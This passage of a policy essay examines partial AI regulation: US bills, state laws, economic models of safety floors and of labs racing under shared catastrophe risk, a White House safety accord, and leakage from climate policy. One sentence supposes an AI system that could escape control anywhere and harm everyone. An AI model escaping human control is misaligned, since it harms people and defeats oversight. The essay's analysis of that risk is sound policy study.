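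Koonin's objection applies most directly to the SAFE AI Act, because limits on the growth of capabilities would slow only American companies. He proposes requiring frontier companies to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, without requiring approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to his proposal, although it too would let the government block a model.

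Sunstein's reasoning about countries extends to states, which need not wait for the federal government before acting against local fraud. It supports state action on catastrophic risks less strongly because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, though a state's own share of the benefit may still cover its costs.

Ramzanali and Lenhart would probably consider all three bills incomplete because, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, they cover advanced models but not data brokers, cloud computing or app stores. Timing is a more immediate reason to keep the state laws. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If it overrode state laws on the day it passed, frontier developers would have fewer standing duties until then than they do now.

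### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about how those outside a rule would respond to it. A rule on frontier developers does more harm if uncovered companies can catch up quickly and take less care, and less if they would have reached the same capabilities anyway. Koonin expects rivals to keep developing AI regardless of any agreements they have signed. Abiri doubts that deregulation would keep rivals behind for long. Neither estimates how much additional risky development a particular American rule would cause, which determines whether the rule backfires.

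People also disagree about whether the harm is local or shared. Sunstein's argument is strong for fraud, where a country acting alone can protect its residents, and weaker for a system that could escape control anywhere and harm everyone. Many rules affect both kinds of harm. A safety test may protect local users from a faulty product and also delay a model that matters to the international race, so its supporters and opponents can both describe it accurately and still reach opposite conclusions.

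The last disagreement is over whether a first rule makes wider rules more likely. Sunstein thinks that domestic climate rules probably encourage international action, though he doesn't argue this at length. In the debates about a pause, some people hoped to build on a modest early success, while others doubted that most partial pauses would lead to lasting measures such as global monitoring of computing power. ICLE warns that early rules can outlive their usefulness and prefers to wait for evidence. Waiting is sensible if the harm in the meantime is reversible. Ramzanali and Lenhart fear that each quick fix makes the eventual reform harder. A weak first rule can be worth adopting even if it does some immediate harm, provided it leads to a broad one, but if it uses up the political will for reform, it can do lasting damage even when its direct effects are good.

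## What models and evidence show about partial AI rules

Four recent models predict how AI companies would respond to a partial rule or to a rival's restraint, based on explicit assumptions about what the companies want. These assumptions are crude, and they differ enough that the models give conflicting results on what one company's restraint achieves.

### Rules for one stage of development

Often one company, the developer, trains a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it to a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies.

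In the simplest version, the developer brings the product to safety level a, and the specialist then raises it to b. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for safer products, so the model assumes that revenue equals b and that the companies split it equally. The developer then earns b/2 − a² and the specialist earns b/2 − (b − a)². Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

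Suppose the regulator requires a safety of 0.49 from the specialist alone. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49. That costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so complying is just worthwhile. The developer also collects 0.245, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore invests nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore backfires, and the lowest floors in that range reduce safety the most. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. A floor of 0.5 or above can't backfire, because any product that complies is at least as safe as before.

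| Floor | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 on specialist | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 on developer, 1 on specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a floor of 0.6, the developer does only enough to keep the specialist in business. If the floor is above 2, the companies cannot both cover their costs, so there is no product.

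The last row shows the best joint outcome for the two companies, but they can't reach it on their own because each pays the full cost of its safety work and receives only half of the revenue from it. If the developer invested 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would add 0.25 rather than 0.5, because it would then earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. Floors on both companies prevent this, which is why both gain from them. A weak floor on the specialist alone makes the developer's underinvestment worse, much as a tax on the polluting monopolist can worsen the shortage of output.

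A floor can also backfire when the companies split revenue unequally. With a floor of 0.49, the developer stops investing if its fixed share of the revenue is between about 4% and 51%. With a larger share, it has to invest something to keep the specialist in business. Laufer and colleagues also work through a case in which the companies negotiate the split after the regulator announces a floor of 0.49. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as without the rule, while the specialist breaks even, but safety still falls to 0.49. Their general proof covers every fixed split that gives both companies some revenue, but the range of harmful floors shrinks as the specialist's share grows. If the specialist keeps 90% of the revenue, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 backfire.

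These results assume that the regulator can measure safety exactly and that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglected. The second assumption is reasonable for a chatbot's medical advice, but much less so for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, which a small company adapting the model may be unable to remove. In that case the specialist would need the developer's help to comply, so the developer could not leave the work to the specialist.

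Rules that cover only the use of AI, which Koonin would accept, are the kind that can lower final safety in this model. This happens if the floor is slightly below the safety the market already delivers. The state laws and federal bills on frontier AI mostly cover development instead. In the model, a moderate floor on the developer alone raises final safety, because the specialist still adds its own 0.25.

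### When one company slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches the dangerous levels, but it spends longer at each level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win it.

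Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The timing and the risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, they spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 69 months, with a 6% risk of catastrophe.

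The labs don't slow down on their own, because a single lab needs a larger reduction in danger to justify delay than the group does. For the group, one more month of delay is justified if it lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the accumulated danger of catastrophe) by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving the profits later. A single lab needs a reduction of 8.3 points. It bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 points, and the fear of losing the prize adds the other 7.5.

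Gan then holds one lab to a slower pace and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Response of the other two | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab itself. If the other two had stayed at 50%, the risk in the first row would be about 61%. Because they slow down, it is 57%. Unilateral restraint therefore helps here, but much less than a common rule of the same strictness. The 6% risk also depends on an extreme slowdown. If a common rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months, the lowest achievable risk is 47%.

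Rivals can also speed up. When one lab slows slightly, the others' odds of winning improve. That makes a further head start more valuable to them, but gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. Which effect is larger depends on the ratio of the prize to what each surviving lab is worth without it. With N labs, rivals speed up if this ratio is below N(N − 2), which is 3 for three labs and 8 for four. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. Gan's baseline has a ratio of exactly 3, the threshold for three labs, so rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown, but they do slow down in response to the larger ones in the table.

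In the cases Gan reports, rivals never add more danger than the restrained lab removes, so restraint never backfires. But the model leaves out the rivals that critics of partial pauses worry about most. Its labs are identical, so none can be a careless latecomer that catches up while a careful leader waits. It also has no foreign labs, so a rule for every American lab counts as a common rule, whereas Koonin would call it unilateral.

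*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and assumes that the danger depends only on the more advanced one. If one firm stops and the other continues, the risk remains, so stopping helps only if it gets the other firm to stop too. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab adds its own danger, so one lab that slows down reduces the total.

Firms racing to develop AI can stop before disaster if they see each other's decisions immediately. Past a certain level of technology, each firm would rather stop if its rival does, so a firm that stops there can count on the other to follow. If detection is slow, neither wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster. Fast enough detection guarantees that they eventually stop, although each still has a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. But if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never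 stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Koonin's point that outsiders cannot tell what a data centre is training therefore matters even when two companies would both prefer to stop. In this model, rules that make development visible could help without directly limiting development. They don't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can lead a firm to wait for its rival to stop when it would otherwise have stopped immediately.

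### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

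Each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties, though it leaves open turning these steps into law later.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it covers safety work and leaves each lab free to choose its speed. In his model, a voluntary promise about speed would not last, since each lab would gain by breaking it. He thinks the accord could still lower risk by getting labs to do more or better safety research. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, or to 4% if there were also a common rule on speed.

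Labs in the model undo part of the benefit of safety work by racing harder. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But faster development would now be less dangerous, so the labs would speed up, and the risk would fall only to 66%. In Gan's calculations for higher productivity, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. A rule that improves safety without addressing speed therefore still lowers the risk, but by less than it would if the labs kept the same pace.

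That conclusion is about incentives, and the model does not cover how well the accord's audits work. Making the four steps compulsory could improve compliance, but each lab would still decide how fast to go.

### How the distortions interact

The polluting monopolist's two distortions pushed output in opposite directions, so correcting either one alone did harm. The two distortions in Gan's model, the contest for the prize and the danger each lab imposes on the others, both push labs to go faster. If arriving early no longer improved a lab's odds of winning, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If the contest remained but each lab bore all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%. Removing both distortions would lower it to 6%. A regulator who can correct only one of them should therefore do so.

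The figures depend on the assumed level of danger. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Either correction alone still slows the labs a great deal, but correcting the shared danger now slows them more than removing the contest does.

Market power, by contrast, restrains the race in these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental tasks. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk rises. Gan gets a similar result, with a risk of 53% for two labs, 75% for three, and 81% for four or five.

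Antitrust policy that brings in more frontier developers could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe, just as competition raised pollution in the monopoly example. This does not show that monopoly is better overall, because Gan's calculation leaves out what customers gain from competition. The size of that gain matters if the danger is much lower than he assumes.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the effect of limiting resources such as computing power depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is below a critical level, and more dangerous above it. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that firms with few competitors may use extra resources for safety as well as capability. With few firms, a limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it riskier, while in a crowded market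 it would lower the risk.

Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so they may as well try to win. They would therefore have reason to welcome a common rule. According to the article, even one firm's commitment to slow down should lead its rivals to slow down too, if they believe it. This prediction is more optimistic than the one from Gan's model, in which the rivals' response depends on the prize.

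Gan identifies one policy that would remove both distortions in his model without any limit on speed. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about building more capable models, no lab could get ahead. All labs would also add to a single shared danger, so each would face the same balance of risk and reward as the group when choosing its pace. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Under a partial version, in which labs publish late or keep some research private, some of the competition would return. Foreign rivals could also read the published research, but the model leaves them out.

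### Leakage and withheld products

These results follow from assumptions and are not direct evidence of how much activity a real AI rule would displace. Climate economists have more experience with displacement, which they call leakage and measure as the share of one region's emission cuts that is offset by increases elsewhere. In 2012 the Energy Modeling Forum, a research group based at Stanford, compared twelve economic models of a climate policy that only industrialised countries adopted. Leakage in the models ranged from 5% to 19% and averaged 12%, so most of the cut remained.

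A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but AI developers outside a rule may be less careful than those inside it. If 12% of the development a rule prevents moves elsewhere, and harms add up, the rule increases total harm only when the displaced work is more than about eight times as dangerous as the work it replaces. If 50% moves, the displaced work needs to be only more than twice as dangerous.

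The climate figure is a poor guide to which of these cases applies to AI. Much carbon leakage happens because countries that burn less fuel make it cheaper for everyone else, and AI research has no close equivalent. A company can also copy a trained model in hours, much faster than it could move a steel plant, although advanced chips and experienced researchers are harder to replace. The sum also fails if Fudenberg and Koh are right that only the most advanced developer matters. A small amount of displacement could then change the risk greatly if it changed which developer was most advanced, or not at all if it didn't.

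AI companies have responded to European rules by holding back products. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because regulation there was unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Both companies were responding to regulation of matters such as personal data and competition, not catastrophic risk.

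Withholding a product also differs from displacement. European customers went without these features for a time, but neither decision moved the research behind them to a laxer country. Withdrawal protects local people from harms that come from use, such as those caused by a faulty product, though they lose the product. It may protect nobody from harms that come from development, because the company can keep building the same system and sell it elsewhere.
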